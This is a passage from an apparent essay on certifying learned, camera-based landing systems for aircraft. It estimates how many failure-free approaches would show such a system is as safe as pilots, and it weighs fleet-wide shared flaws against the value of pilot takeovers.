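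$$P_{\text{new}}\le P_{\text{old}}+r$$

where $r$ is the probability that the new network fails on an approach that the old one handles correctly. If this never happens in 30,000 representative approaches, $r$ is below 10⁻⁴. The new network can then inherit a claim of 10⁻³ almost intact, but not a claim of 10⁻⁷. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes methods that carry over more of the old record if engineers can assume that the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, this assumption needs evidence of its own.

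### Compared with whom?

Some argue that the standard for learned landing is too strict, because pilots also make mistakes, many runways have no ILS, and satellite signals can be jammed. They conclude that if a learned system would do better than current practice, people die unnecessarily every year it is delayed. Others argue that new technology must not reduce the safety passengers already have, and that one flaw in a network can recur in every aircraft that uses the network.

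Even if a learned system only had to land airliners as safely as pilots do, showing this would probably still take a very large number of approaches. This estimate assumes that airliners have fatal accidents at 10 to 100 times the 10⁻⁹ target rate, or between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and that half of them happen during approach and landing. Bloomfield and Rushby give an average flight time of about 90 minutes, so there would be one such accident in roughly 13 million to 130 million landings. Showing that a learned system is no worse would take 40 million to 400 million approaches without a failure, which is one to ten years of all the world's airline flights. If every fatal accident happened during approach and landing, the number of approaches needed would halve, and a higher accident rate would reduce it in proportion.

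The public may not accept a system that only matches pilots, either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Volkswagen's then head as saying that even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 yearly road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. They report a widely accepted view that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At the accident rates assumed above, an airliner system 10 to 100 times safer than today's record would be close to the existing target of 10⁻⁹.

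The comparison is more favourable to learned systems in light aircraft. According to EASA figures cited in Daedalean's study, 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, although many of these are not fatal. The FAA's older figure for single-engine aircraft in restricted visibility is one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours. If 41% of those fatal accidents also happened during landing, and flights lasted an hour, there would be one fatal landing accident in about 24,000 flights. A developer could show an improvement on that with about 73,000 clean approaches. But an ordinary camera sees little more than a pilot in fog or cloud, so it helps least in the conditions where pilots have the worst record, and it works best in clear daylight, when pilots are harder to beat.

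The harm from delay also depends on what happens without the camera. If satellite signals fail near an unequipped airport, the crew can usually divert to an airport with an ILS or, in good weather, land by eye. A diversion takes extra time and fuel but seldom leads to deaths. The case for using the camera is much stronger when the only pilot has collapsed, but such an emergency doesn't justify routine use.

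Much of the safety benefit is available with a backup in place. A camera that warns a pilot about a bad approach, or detects a false satellite position, can save lives at steps 2 and 3. The argument about delay is therefore a good reason to approve those uses quickly, but it only weakly supports removing the pilot or the ILS.

The argument about a shared flaw is sound but needs qualification. At the same average failure rate, a fleet whose aircraft all run the same network has no more accidents in the long run than a fleet whose pilots make unrelated mistakes. After a first accident, the authority can ground the whole fleet and engineers can correct the flaw everywhere, which nobody can do with human error. The danger is greatest when many aircraft encounter the same trigger before anyone can react. For example, a database update with wrong runway widths could reach a thousand aircraft overnight.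 Small initial fleets and staggered updates would limit this risk, but they would not reveal how many other flaws remain.

Removing the pilot would save lives only if pilots' interventions did more harm than good. This could happen, since a pilot may take over from a system that was right and then land badly. Step 4 would provide the evidence. Engineers could reconstruct every takeover and estimate what would have happened without it. If pilots had prevented 30 accidents and caused one, removing them would lead to 29 more accidents over the same number of landings.
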